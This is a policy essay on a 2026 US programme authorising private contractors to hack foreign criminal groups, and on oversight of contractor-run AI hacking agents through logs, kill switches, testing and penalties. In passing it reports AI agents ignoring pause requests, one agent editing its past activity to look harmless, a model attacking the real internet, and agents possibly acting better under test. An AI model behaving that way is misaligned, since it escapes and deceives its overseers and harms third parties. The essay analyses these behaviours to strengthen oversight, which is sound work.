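Five months later the President signed the memorandum. Lind's denial is still defensible, because the memorandum does not let companies attack anyone on their own authority. Cairncross's denial is much harder to reconcile with a programme that lets companies destroy foreign systems under contract. By September he was defending the programme, saying it would benefit all Americans (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*).

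### A narrower pilot in the Senate

The Senate Armed Services Committee included a more cautious proposal in its version of the 2027 defence bill. Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* describes a pilot in which contractors would use their own infrastructure to break into systems, under the direction of US Cyber Command. They would only gain access, and government staff would carry out any disruption, because US law does not currently allow contractors to do so.

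Much of the time in an operation goes to gaining access to a system, which can take months or years. Somebody then has to maintain that access as the owner updates the software, perhaps for years before any order to attack. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, said that Cyber Command clearly could not penetrate everything the president might one day want to attack. Some experts put China's advantage in cyber personnel at ten to one. Charlie Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, said that contractors working on their own systems could use a new tool at once, without waiting for the military to buy it.

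Foreign governments may not care much about the difference between access and attack. Lin compared the pilot to North Korea digging a tunnel under the border and not sending anyone through it. Kurt Sanger, a former Cyber Command lawyer, thought the pilot was closer to a minor trespass than a burglary. Gary Brown, the command's first senior legal counsel, warned that contractors who hack from their own systems could become legitimate military targets. A former military cyber commander asked what oversight would look like and said it would need significant attention from humans, not AI.

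The House and Senate have to agree on one bill before any of this becomes law. On November 2, banks, utilities and other industries were still asking Congress to use the defence bill to renew a law on sharing threat information (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*), so the bill was apparently still open to changes and the pilot not yet law.

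### What the memorandum permits

On August 12, before Congress had acted, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) ordered the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security to set up a programme through the National Coordination Center, part of a federal task force on homeland security. To take part, companies must be American, pass vetting and sign a contract with one of the two departments.

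They may then carry out surveillance operations, which secretly break into systems to collect information, and effects operations, which manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems or the data on them. This goes well beyond the Senate pilot, though the permitted targets are foreign criminal groups, not governments. The official justification is the scale of the crime. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) puts American consumers' reported losses at more than $20.8 billion in 2025.

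Two executive directors, one from each department, run the programme. Before the company acts, they must consult each other, review every "package" (apparently a proposal for an operation) and give the company written approval and direction. Nothing suggests that i-Soon had such approval before it allegedly broke into the New York State Assembly's email.

However, one clause of the memorandum describes the directors approving operations "by personnel of their respective departments". ComplexDiscovery points out that this could mean companies only build tools and propose targets while federal staff do the hacking. The memorandum elsewhere defines participating companies as those authorised to "conduct cyber operations", so the companies probably do the hacking. Their lawyers will want a clear answer, because a company that never accesses a foreign system would have far less legal exposure.

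The value of written approval also depends on what the proposal contains. The memorandum calls for standard templates but does not specify whether a proposal must list each system or can name only a gang and a goal. An official who approves twelve named servers sets a scope that others can check. If the official instead approves a plan to "disrupt this gang's infrastructure" and the company uses an AI agent, the agent may choose the servers.

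The directors may not approve operations with "Critical Outcomes", meaning those likely to kill or seriously injure someone or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Cooper and Chertoff (2026) note in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* that it is unclear whether anyone more senior could approve them. Operations could also do a lot of damage without being prohibited. One that wiped a foreign company's records, for example, might be allowed if nobody was likely to get hurt. Officials also have to predict the outcome, which is difficult if they are wrong about what an agent can reach, as Anthropic and Irregular were for three months.

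A classified annex governs much of the rest, including how officials verify that a target is a criminal group and how they keep companies' operations from conflicting with military or intelligence operations. The public text does not mention AI agents, but the annex may contain stricter limits, perhaps including some on AI.

It does tell the National Coordination Center to use automation "to streamline Program elements wherever appropriate". Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack*, a law firm's analysis, reads this as encouraging automation and warns that AI agents would make operations more likely to exceed their approved limits. The warning is reasonable, but the instruction concerns how the government runs the programme, not how companies hack. For example, officials could use software to sort proposals. If companies also used AI to write the proposals, a director might sign a package that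 no person had read closely.

### When an operation goes too far

A company that discovers it has exceeded the approved limits must stop, follow procedures for limiting its use of any information it should not have, and immediately notify the National Coordination Center, which tells the Justice Department. The memorandum's examples of exceeding the limits all involve Americans or American systems hit by accident. These are only examples, so hitting a foreign hospital outside the approved targets should count too, but it would be better if the procedures made that explicit.

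The rule for dangerous operations is oddly weaker. A company that comes to believe an approved operation may have Critical Outcomes must notify the government, but that clause does not require it to stop. The procedures could add that requirement.

Jason Kikta, another panellist at the Institute for Security and Technology, thought the memorandum protected Americans from accidental targeting but not from deliberate targeting. This criticism seems too harsh, because the procedures must also ensure that any operation aimed at an American has the necessary authorisation, including from a court if the law requires it, before the directors approve it.

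A bigger weakness is that the duty to stop begins only when the company discovers the problem. Discovery took as long as three months in the 2026 tests, and a company that would have to report whatever it found might avoid looking closely.

### What a $1 million bond is worth

Under the memorandum, the two departments may require a company to put up at least $1 million, as a bond or in escrow, which it loses if it breaks its contract. The text leaves that decision to the departments, although Cybersecurity Dive described the bond as a requirement.

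How much care would such a bond buy? Suppose a company is considering a precaution, such as paying someone to watch an agent throughout an operation. Call its cost per operation c. The chance of exceeding scope is q0 without the precaution and q1 with it, d is the chance that the government finds out, and B is the bond. If the company cares only about the bond, the precaution pays only if

(q0 − q1) × d × B ≥ c

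In an example with invented numbers, 10 percent of operations exceed their scope without the precaution, and the government detects half of these, so the company loses an average of $50,000 per operation. With the precaution, only 2 percent exceed their scope, and the average loss falls to $10,000. The bond therefore justifies spending up to $40,000 per operation on the precaution, which might pay for close supervision of a short operation but probably not of one that lasts a year.

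The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Most the company would spend per operation |
|---|---|
| None | $40,000 |
| The government detects only 10 percent of excesses | $8,000 |
| One bond covers 20 operations, and the company need not replace it once lost | About $23,000 |
| Detection also costs the company $5 million in future business | $240,000 |

The last row suggests that the annual review of each company, which could end its participation, may be a stronger check than the bond. The $1 million bond is also less than 1 percent of what Twenty, the start-up that sells offensive AI software, has raised from investors.

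The bond could even discourage companies from reporting their own mistakes. A company that knows it has gone too far might lose the whole $1 million if it reports the mistake, but would lose $500,000 on average by keeping quiet if the chance of detection is still one half. The memorandum does not promise that a company that reports promptly will keep its bond. The departments should probably write that promise into their contracts.

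A company does not necessarily take more care when its AI agent exceeds its scope more often. If the agent did so in 30 percent of operations without the precaution and 22 percent with it, the company would lose its bond more often, but the difference would still be eight percentage points, and the bond would still justify spending only $40,000 on the precaution.

### Control in place of deniability

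The memorandum requires "complete oversight and control" of the companies and states that they will act exclusively on the government's behalf, whereas most governments that use proxies keep their distance from those proxies.

The main reason is American law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts the lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity of a law enforcement agency. A company can use this exemption only if its hacking counts as the agency's activity. Cooper and Chertoff point out that no court has directly decided whether the exemption covers private companies. The President cannot change the statute. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told the Institute for Security and Technology's panel that the memorandum creates no new authorities.

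The United States gives up most of its deniability by claiming control. Officials can still keep an individual operation secret or refuse to comment on it. But a foreign government that traced an attack to a participating company could quote the memorandum as evidence that Washington had directed it, and the company would have a strong incentive to agree if it faced a lawsuit or criminal charges. The United States would struggle to describe a vetted contractor as a criminal acting for himself, as Russia could plausibly describe Belan.

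Gary Corn, a former senior lawyer at Cyber Command, told Cybersecurity Dive that the United States is responsible for any attack a participating company conducts, even one that breaks the programme's rules. He is probably right about operations that officials actually supervise, because a state with effective control over an operation remains responsible when the people carrying it out ignore an instruction. His claim is less clearly right about a contractor that hacks someone for a private client on the side. The United States would be responsible for that only if American law had given the company governmental authority and the company was using that authority at the time.

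American law may leave the company without immunity in these cases. Contractors can sometimes share the government's immunity from lawsuits, but according to Cooper and Chertoff, the Supreme Court recently held in *Hencely v. Fluor* that this does not cover conduct the government never specifically ordered or authorised. They warn that an AI agent that bypasses its limits would "by definition" be operating outside government supervision. If an agent strayed into a hospital's systems, the United States might therefore have to answer to the hospital's government while the hospital sued the company. The United States would also have to explain how an operation under its complete control came to be outside its supervision.

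### Hitting another state's proxy

The programme excludes groups that are "an institutional part of a foreign government" or that work wholly under a foreign government's direction. Officials must assume that a group falls in neither category unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. The exclusion is much narrower than the ban on pursuing state-associated groups that CSIS describes. As Corn noted, many proxies do not work wholly under a government's direction.

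Belan allegedly worked for the FSB while also stealing for himself, so even perfect intelligence about that relationship might not have put a gang like his off limits. i-Soon sold to dozens of Chinese bureaus but allegedly chose some of its victims itself, so a lawyer could argue that it was not wholly state-run either. The presumption further expands the range of possible targets, since it also covers groups whose connections nobody has established.

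A company could therefore propose a strike on another state's proxy, and the directors could approve it, without anyone breaking a rule. Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* (2026) gives the example of Maksim Yakubets, the alleged leader of the criminal group Evil Corp. The US Treasury says he also worked for the FSB. Justin Sherman, who runs a research firm in Washington, said companies would lack some of the government's intelligence on such groups, and agencies can declassify only part of it. The Department of Homeland Security did not answer questions about who would be responsible if a company hit the wrong target.

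The risk could also be an opportunity to turn deniability against the states that rely on it. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, suggested that the programme could force Moscow either to admit its ties to a gang or to let the gang take the damage. Cooper and Chertoff think the presumption may signal that disrupting state proxies is a priority. But Daniel added that the United States would have to choose targets carefully, because accidentally hitting Russian intelligence officers could have much greater consequences.

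The problem could arise sooner with Iran. In 2026 hackers attacked American water and waste treatment plants, and Cooper and Chertoff think Iranian proxies were probably responsible. The memorandum lets local agencies bring such threats to participating companies, which may then propose a response. If the intelligence on the attackers' sponsor was good but not quite "clear", a contractor working for a law enforcement programme could end up in a conflict with Iran.

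Even a correctly identified gang may be operating through other people's hijacked computers. Paul Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, told Cybersecurity Dive that operations would inevitably pass through systems in many other countries, whose governments would object.

### Scale, speed and China

Supporters' best argument is that the government has too few people for the amount of crime. Ransomware gangs, fraudsters and scam compounds in Asia are numerous and usually less dangerous to provoke than a foreign military. CSIS points out that some large companies own vast networks and have intelligence on criminals that approaches a state's. It also welcomes the memorandum's openness to small firms, which have found it hard to enter the American market for offensive tools. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who would once have hated the idea, told Cybersecurity Dive that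 he now accepts trying it, but only with very specific criteria for whether it is making things better or worse.

The argument about China fits the Senate pilot better than it fits the memorandum. Contractors who pursue ransomware gangs do not give Cyber Command access to Chinese networks, though they might free some officials for other work or develop skills that the military could use later.

The programme is also unlikely to be fast. Two directors must consult each other on every operation, and the military, the intelligence agencies and several departments must check that it will not disrupt their own work. Leiserson said he did not want a company "blowing up" a Justice Department investigation just before an indictment, but he also wanted more operations, and he could not see how the memorandum would achieve both. Establishing whether a gang has a state sponsor could alone take months,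 according to CSIS. By then the gang may have moved to other servers. Officials could save time by relaxing these checks, but the checks are the main difference between this programme and hacking back.

### Deibert's objections

Deibert argued against private offensive operations in April, before the memorandum, and was thinking mainly of the Pentagon. Three of his objections still apply, though the memorandum partly addresses some of them.

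Deibert writes that federal law requires military commanders to notify Congress of offensive operations, while the chief executive of a contractor has no such duty. Legislators might have to subpoena executives, who could then claim commercial confidentiality. Under the memorandum, Congress could instead question the two federal directors, which should be easier. But the duty Deibert describes applies to the military, and this is a law enforcement programme. The public text does not require any report to Congress, and the programme's first status report, due in February 2027, goes to two White House officials. CSIS could not tell which of the homeland security, judiciary or intelligence committees would be in charge, and worried that some matters would have no committee overseeing them. Legislators might therefore not know about operations they have the right to ask about.

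Deibert also expects conflicts of interest. Companies work for profit and may treat compliance as a cost to minimise, and officials who supervise them may hope to work for them later. The memorandum adds another conflict by letting participating companies sign commercial agreements with other businesses and use those businesses' information to propose operations. A bank could give evidence about its attackers to a hacking company it already does business with, and the company would then ask the government for permission to strike. Officials still decide whether to approve the operation, unlike in i-Soon's speculative hacking, but the bank's commercial relationship could influence which criminals they hear about first. Companies must disclose these agreements to the government, which reduces the risk.

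Deibert's third objection is that hiring many firms gives foreign spies more targets. Government agencies follow common security standards and undergo audits, while security at private firms varies widely, and a firm may have several governments as clients. This is his strongest point, given what happened at Hacking Team, i-Soon and Trenchant. Vetting would catch some weak firms, but it did not catch Trenchant's general manager. Deibert also expects firms to stockpile software flaws, which would leave everyone who uses the software exposed. The US government has a process for deciding when to tell software makers about flaws so they can fix them, but he doubts it would work for flaws held by contractors.

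His claim that the operations are acts of war is less convincing, at least for this programme. The memorandum bars any operation that amounts to a use of force under international law, and seizing a ransomware gang's servers would often fall well short of that. His warning that other countries would follow the American example is more plausible. Russia, China and Iran already use private hackers, mostly for spying, and Washington would find it harder to object if they openly hired the same hackers for sabotage.

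### What worries the companies

Many of the companies the government wants to attract also have doubts. Bailey said they would be "buying a lot of risk without much protection". They are protected only while they follow the government's directions exactly, with no discretion. A company might find that hard to promise if its agent chooses how to reach a goal.

The federal government also cannot shield companies from foreign courts. An employee who hacked a server in another country on the US government's orders might be arrested on holiday there, as Xu was in Milan. US state computer crime laws still apply, and the memorandum does not address private lawsuits, insurance or whether the government would cover a company's losses. Bailey added that companies could lose some of their legal powers to defend their own networks, because Congress did not intend those powers for firms acting for the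 government.

Retaliation is the other worry. The administration counts Mexican drug cartels as transnational criminal organisations, and companies have told policymakers that they fear for their staff. Deibert mentions a precedent involving a military target, Israel's 2019 bombing of a building in Gaza that reportedly housed Hamas hackers. Chris Painter, a former State Department cyber coordinator, told Defense One that companies could "paint the target on themselves" if their part in an operation became public. Secrecy rules might not prevent such disclosure.

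Large multinationals have the most to lose abroad and may decline the work or pass it to smaller firms. Jen Ellis, another panellist, said it was unclear whether the memorandum would allow such subcontracting. If it did, the government would also have to supervise the subcontractors.

CSIS proposes that Congress give participating companies blanket legal protection for the first year and then reconsider. That would probably attract more firms, but it would also remove the threat of lawsuits before anyone knew how careful the firms were. Unless the protection excluded operations that exceeded their approved scope, much of the remaining financial pressure would come from the optional bond and the hope of another contract.

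### The missing procedures

The memorandum left many of these questions to operating procedures, which the directors had to establish within 60 days, by October 11. No operation may go ahead without these procedures. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that on October 15 the administration was still moving to staff the programme's leadership, and that payment and protections for companies remained unresolved. By early December there was no public sign that the procedures were finished, though the memorandum does not require the government to publish them, so officials may have completed them in private.

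## Safeguards for autonomous agents run by contractors

While officials were drafting the procedures for the August programme, a researcher at the think tank IAPS published eight guardrails in Just Security for any AI agents that companies might use in the programme. Other IAPS researchers had already argued in *When AI Runs the Operations*, also in Just Security, that the riskiest uses of such agents should need approval at the top of government. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) at West Point, the US Army's academy, set out the research that armed forces would need before relying on such agents in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*. They call the gap between what agents can do and people's ability to supervise them a "control deficit".

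These proposals are clearer about which safeguards should exist than about who should run them. That matters a great deal when a contractor operates the agent, because if the contractor also runs a safeguard, officials learn from it only what the contractor passes on. The table lists the eight guardrails in order and gives who should run each one. Most of these assignments are judgements, since the original list makes few of its own.

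| Safeguard | Who should run it | Who would notice if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Government testers | Perhaps nobody until the agent is on a real network |
| Certification | A named senior official and a political leader | Congressional committees, if they receive the reasons |
| Live monitoring | Officials, alongside the contractor's own staff | The victim, or someone who reads the log later |
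| A means to halt the agent | The government, with a second control at the contractor | Whoever tries to use it |
| Tamper-proof logs | The government | An auditor who compares them with other records |
| Narrow targets | The officials who approve each operation | An auditor who compares the log with the approved list |
| Penalties | The department that signed the contract, and the courts | Other contractors, who would see that breaches cost little |
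| Reports to the legislature | The National Coordination Center | Legislators, but only if somebody else tells them |

### Testing and certification

Testing should show how an agent behaves before it can hurt anyone. Just Security calls for tests on realistic and highly secure "cyber ranges", simulated networks cut off from real systems. Government staff should run the tests, because a contractor that gets paid once its agent enters service has a reason to choose easy ones.

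Tests can mislead even when they are run honestly. Dotterrer and colleagues cite research in which agents that succeeded on simulated networks found nothing on live company networks. They add that tests can also understate what an agent could do in practice with skilled people and good tools around it. This second error is more worrying for safety. An agent's restraint is even harder to test. In one of Anthropic's 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a staged environment and attacked it. An agent that can make this mistake might also recognise a real test and behave better than usual.

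In the same incidents, even Anthropic and Irregular did not notice for about three months that their test machines were connected to the internet. A contractor working to a deadline would probably check less.

Certification makes particular people answerable for the decision to use an agent. Under the guardrails, senior officials would certify that the system is fit for use, and political leaders would certify that using it is appropriate. Congressional committees would be told of every decision, including refusals, and the reasons for it. *When AI Runs the Operations* adds a documented risk assessment for each high-risk operation. Its model is the American procedure for covert action, in which the government intends to hide its role.

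That extra approval is meant for very capable agents that can do work that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. A much less capable agent could still stray into a hospital's network, so ordinary certification has to cover weaker agents. Certification also has to be repeated if the contractor switches to a newer model, because the official certified what is in effect a different agent.

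Sign-off is a weak safeguard if the person signing does not know what has happened. OpenAI's tests resumed after the July 4 crash because the people fixing it did not know what the agents were doing. An official who relied on a contractor's summary could easily approve an agent without knowing what it was doing.

### What the Pentagon's rules cover

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, would be the obvious place for such duties, but its text expressly excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) noted the exclusion when the current version came out, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted it again in March. For the weapons it covers, the directive requires reliable performance under realistic conditions and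 designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as the Department of Defense summarised it.

The exclusion still seems to be in force. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed yearly after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed in early September, and by early December there was no public sign of a new version.

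Leaving cyber out makes some sense, since the directive is about weapons that apply force and many hacking tools only copy files. But it is odd that the directive covers an armed drone that picks its own targets and not an agent that can switch off a city's power. Reporting rules attached to the directive have the same gap. ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists a provision that would require the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days whenever it waives the directive for a weapon, but hacking agents need no waiver because the directive doesn't apply to them.

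*Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), a separate Department of War rule that took effect on July 15, fills part of the gap. It covers any code that uses "decision logic to cause an attack effect", including AI. Testers consider more than 20 factors, including collateral damage, misuse, how operators command the tool, and whether someone else could take it over and reuse it. Before settling the test plan, they must also identify possible interactions with critical infrastructure and nuclear command systems, and set strict boundaries for the tests.

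These are serious requirements, but quite a lot falls outside them:

- The National Security Agency keeps its own authority to test tools for signals intelligence.
- Work under intelligence law, rather than military law, is generally excluded.
- The instruction binds only the Pentagon, so it does not reach the August programme, which the Justice and Homeland Security departments run.
- Unmodified, publicly available software is exempt. That might include a downloaded AI model, although the code that turns the model into an attack agent should still count.

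Commanders can also waive some, but not all, of the tests in an emergency. A commander may ask US Cyber Command for a waiver of unlimited length, and it decides how much time to grant. Staff must complete the skipped tests afterwards and report on them. Contractors may run some of the development tests, provided evaluators can still reach an independent judgement.

This rule is mainly about testing. It requires testers to examine how people control a tool, but does not specify how many decisions a person must make once the tool is in use. Dotterrer and colleagues complain that American presidents have encouraged the use of AI in cyber operations without producing new policies, laws or authorities for it. The July instruction partly addresses that complaint.

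### Watching and stopping an agent

Live monitoring should catch a mistake while someone can still limit the damage. Dotterrer and colleagues point out that if people verify every action, the agent loses its speed advantage, and if they check too rarely, errors build up unnoticed. Nobody yet knows how often to check. Dotterrer and colleagues suggest research into agents that flag the decisions they are least sure of. This would help when an agent remains uncertain, but not when it reasons away its uncertainty, as Mythos 5 did.

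Full human review could require more people than i-Soon ever employed, so software will have to do the initial screening. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven signs the software could look for, including deception, attempts to avoid shutdown, and acquiring resources without permission. A hacking agent deliberately does some of these things to its victims. The monitor therefore has to distinguish deceiving a target from deceiving the agent's operators, and to check every new system against the authorised list.

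The institute also proposes warning levels from 0 to 5, which officials could use to decide in advance when they must step in. Isolated incidents in real use are Level 2, and evidence of strategic concealment is Level 4. The scale describes AI in general, but for a single agent inside a foreign network, officials should not wait for Level 4. One unexplained departure from scope seems reason enough to pause the agent.

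A contractor might well try to save money on monitoring. OpenAI is far richer than most contractors and had a strong interest in its own security, yet its alarm did not go off until eight days after its agents had reached Hugging Face's servers.

Anyone who notices a problem needs a way to stop the agent. This is especially important for agents that break into networks, because they cannot do their job while following Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Dotterrer and colleagues recommend as a supplement to ordinary security practice. Under the rule, one agent should not handle private data, read untrusted material and take consequential actions all at once. An agent that breaks into networks has to do all three, since it holds stolen passwords, reads files that strangers wrote and changes other people's systems. Good design can limit the resulting danger but cannot remove the conflict with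 the rule.

The halt should cut the agent off from its computers and connections instead of asking it to stop, since some of OpenAI's agents ignored requests to pause. The halt also needs a plan for what happens afterwards, because an agent that stops halfway may leave a hospital's files locked or a system open to other intruders.

Long espionage operations are harder to halt because an agent that hides in a network for months may rarely contact its operator, since any message could expose it. Such an agent could be given a permission that expires, so that it stops and removes itself unless an official renews the permission. This would end some operations for no good reason, and a government that found that unacceptable should probably not leave an agent alone for so long.

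Officials would have to practise halting the agent, since they would only find out that a halt doesn't work by trying it. They should not leave the decision to halt to the contractor alone, because a company paid by results loses money whenever it stops. NSO had a good business to protect, and each time WhatsApp closed one way in, it looked for another.

*When AI Runs the Operations* warns against relying on such technical measures alone. Offensive cyber agents are good at defeating security controls, and rival states would have strong reasons to sabotage whatever constrains the agents.

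### Why the government should hold the log

Most problems with hacking contractors come from hidden action, the work that officials never see. A log of the agent's commands could let officials see this work, because it records what the agent did even if the company chose not to mention it.

It does so only if the record leaves the contractor's machines as events occur, neither the company nor the agent can alter it, and somebody reads it. The restriction has to cover the agent because, in AISI's tests, one agent edited its earlier public activity to look harmless. A log kept in the contractor's own files would be little better than a report, since the company could lose embarrassing pages or hand them over a month later, when the official can no longer act.

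The same reasoning applies to the halt. If only the contractor can stop the agent, the official has to persuade the contractor to do it, possibly at night and while dealing with a foreign ministry. A government halt removes that need. Together, the log and the halt give officials what a principal normally lacks, which is knowledge of what the other party is doing and a way to act on it in time.

A log covers only the work that the contractor does on the monitored system, so it would not have recorded Belan's spam campaign if he had run it from another computer. Screening people is therefore still necessary. A log also shows that an agent entered a supplier's network but may not show why, and the agent's own explanation may be wrong.

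The government would also have to protect the records it collects. A single database covering every contractor's operations would be a more valuable target for foreign spies than Hacking Team was. Separate databases for each programme would limit the loss from any one theft, but would make it harder to notice when two contractors' agents were in the same network.

### A log is also evidence

A government that can monitor and stop a contractor's agent will find it difficult to claim that the contractor acted alone. The agent's log would show who approved each step and when, which might make it a victim's best evidence under the effective control test. A state that wants to deny an operation therefore has a reason to refuse the records that would let it supervise the operation.

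Deniability and oversight do conflict, but some of the conflict comes from treating two kinds of record as one. Foreigners can learn who broke in from traces on the victim's network, but not from a log in a government vault unless it leaks. One organisation can attend to both kinds of record. The Pentagon's July instruction, for example, requires testers to consider "attribution", meaning how easily someone could trace a tool to its source, and to keep the test results for later review. In American covert action, similarly, the public may not know who ordered an operation, but the president and certain members of Congress do.

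Secret records can still get out, as i-Soon's chats did when they appeared on GitHub, and a court may also ask for them. Crowell & Moring warns that if an operation under the August programme led to criminal charges, the defendants might obtain the company's code and exploits as evidence and cross-examine its staff. Prosecutors might then have to choose between dropping a case and exposing a method.

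A state that refuses to keep a log gives up supervision but still carries much of the risk. The contractor will probably keep some record for its own purposes, and an agent produces one almost automatically. If the state has no copy, the only account of what it ordered belongs to a company that might leak it, lose it or use it to bargain.

Records can help a government too. Suppose two states' agents are in the same power company's network when the power fails. A state that has logged its agent's actions can quickly work out whether that agent caused the outage and, if it did, tell the victim how to remove it. Without a log, the state's diplomats could only repeat a denial they could not check.

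Openness about who controls an operation may also protect the people carrying it out. In the operation against Flax Typhoon, according to Crowell & Moring, hackers in China retaliated by flooding their opponents with traffic and stopped only when they learned they were attacking the FBI. One episode is weak evidence, but a private company would not have made them stop by identifying itself.

The United States gave up most of its deniability when it claimed control of its contractors, so it has little reason not to keep the log. A government that hired outsiders so that it could disown them would lose much of its deniability by keeping one.

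### Targets, penalties and reports

Restricting an agent to a narrow set of targets limits the damage it can do even if every other safeguard fails. Just Security would allow AI operations only against groups where the benefit clearly outweighs the risks, including loss of control. The August memorandum is more permissive, presuming that a criminal group has no state behind it unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Officials could reverse that presumption for AI agents and leave groups with uncertain state ties to human hackers. A considerable drawback is that many Russian gangs would then be off limits to AI agents.

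The officials who choose an agent's targets may neglect to set limits on them. In the Microsoft Exchange campaign, such limits would have depended on the same Shanghai officers who allegedly directed the use of the software's flaws.

Penalties should make care cheaper than carelessness. Just Security wants them to be stronger whenever a contractor uses AI, for negligence and recklessness as well as breach of contract. Raising the penalty alone could backfire, because the bond already gives companies a reason to hide their mistakes. Let B be what a company loses if officials discover a breach themselves, d the chance that they do, and R what it loses if it reports the breach first. If it cares only about money, it will report when

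R < d × B

With a $1 million bond and a 50 percent chance of discovery, a company does better to report a mistake than to hide it as long as the penalty for a reported mistake is below $500,000. A government log that raised the chance of discovery to 90 percent would raise that limit to $900,000. Without the log, the government has to be more lenient with companies that report their mistakes.

A state also has to be willing to punish a contractor it needs. Russia ignored a request to detain Belan while its officers were allegedly using him, and the United States has lifted some of its sanctions on people and firms in the spyware trade. An agency with only one supplier capable of a job will be tempted to accept an apology instead of punishing the supplier.

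Reports to the legislature bring in people who did not approve the operation. Under the guardrails, the National Coordination Center would tell the defence, intelligence, justice, homeland security and foreign affairs committees whatever it learned about AI operations that exceeded their limits. That would settle the worry that no committee is in charge, but it would spread secrets among many legislators and their staff. A smaller group with a clear duty to act might do better.

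The center can report only what it knows, so it depends on the contractor for information unless it also has the log. Without it, legislators would have to rely on an insider speaking up. Fewer people can do that as agents replace employees, and the law ought to protect those who remain.

The executive branch is not an especially reliable messenger either, to judge by the national cyber director's denial before the August memorandum.

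### The developer's view of the contractor

The company that trained the underlying model can also oversee a contractor. If it hosts the model, it can set terms of use, watch accounts for suspicious activity and close them. It can do this without the contractor's cooperation, and it has a reputation to protect. Anthropic has caught some operations by Chinese users this way and missed others.

The developer cannot easily tell whether an operation has official approval, because authorised hacking looks much like crime from the outside. Unless the government tells the developer which accounts are legitimate, the developer will either block approved operations or let through anyone who claims to work for an agency. But sharing that information means that one more company knows about a secret programme.

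Dotterrer and colleagues argue that military operators will need frontier models without the restrictions that civilian users face. They suggest special government versions and cite OpenAI and Anthropic programmes that already give vetted users wider access for security work. This is reasonable, since a model that refuses to hack is no use for authorised hacking. But a special version would no longer refuse. If it also ran on a classified network, the developer would probably not see how people used it, so refusals and developer monitoring would be weakest when the customer is a state.

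### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic tried to limit how the Pentagon could use Claude. It sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use the model for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally associated with suppliers that an adversary might exploit.

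Courts have disagreed about the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company requested a rehearing on October 13. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

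The government's concern has some merit. Voters can't remove the head of an AI company as they can a president, and it would be strange if a private firm could veto a lawful operation. A developer that switched off an agent partway through an operation might also endanger people or leave a network in a worse state than before. Different developers would set different limits, so the rules for US hacking operations might depend on which developer won the most recent contract.

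The agency and its contractor may both prefer to keep quiet when something goes wrong. The developer understands the model better than either of them and may be the only outsider in a position to object. The judges treated the developer's ability to influence the model as a risk, but the developer would need that ability to repair a dangerous fault.

Memorandum 11, the order that called for a new weapons directive, makes such objections riskier for developers. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reads it as ending contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A summary in Small Wars Journal is slightly narrower, referring to a "repeated pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the memorandum's policy and mentioning waivers of up to a year. Under either reading, a developer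 that objects more than once risks its government business.

A compromise seems possible in which developers keep the right to refuse a contract, or to agree limits before signing it, but give up any power to stop an approved operation on their own. In exchange, they could have a protected way to report concerns to an inspector general or a congressional committee, which would preserve an outside view. This would require a government that wanted to hear those concerns, and the government's refusal to accept any restrictions does not suggest that it does.

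The limits Anthropic asked for, on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons, would not have stopped much of the hacking described so far. Breaking into a foreign ministry is not mass surveillance of Americans, and it does not count as a use of autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's directive. While the dispute continued, the company was reportedly helping the National Security Agency use Mythos.

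### What open-weight models remove

A contractor that runs an open-weight model escapes the developer's oversight. The terms of use may still apply, but the developer has no practical way to detect a breach. Dotterrer and colleagues note that users can also remove the model's refusals. Nobody outside the contractor keeps a record of what the agent did.

Attackers have not needed the best models, so contractors have little reason to accept a supervised one. If a contractor rents its chips from a cloud company, that company could still cut it off. But cloud companies usually check little more than who is paying, and they may not know what the machines are doing.

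Using an open-weight model weakens safeguards less when the government wants to control the agent. The government can run the model on its own servers, have the contractor's staff work there, and keep the logs and the ability to halt the agent. This might well be safer than letting the contractor rent a hosted model, because no private company could interfere and the government would see everything itself. However, there would still be no outsider to notice if the government misused the agent.

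### States that want deniability

A government that hires hackers so it can disown them will not send its logs to a legislature. It may still want a private way to stop an agent, because it wants to avoid an accidental war as much as its rivals do. Other countries cannot count on such a mechanism or verify that it exists, so they have to rely on measures that work without that government's cooperation.

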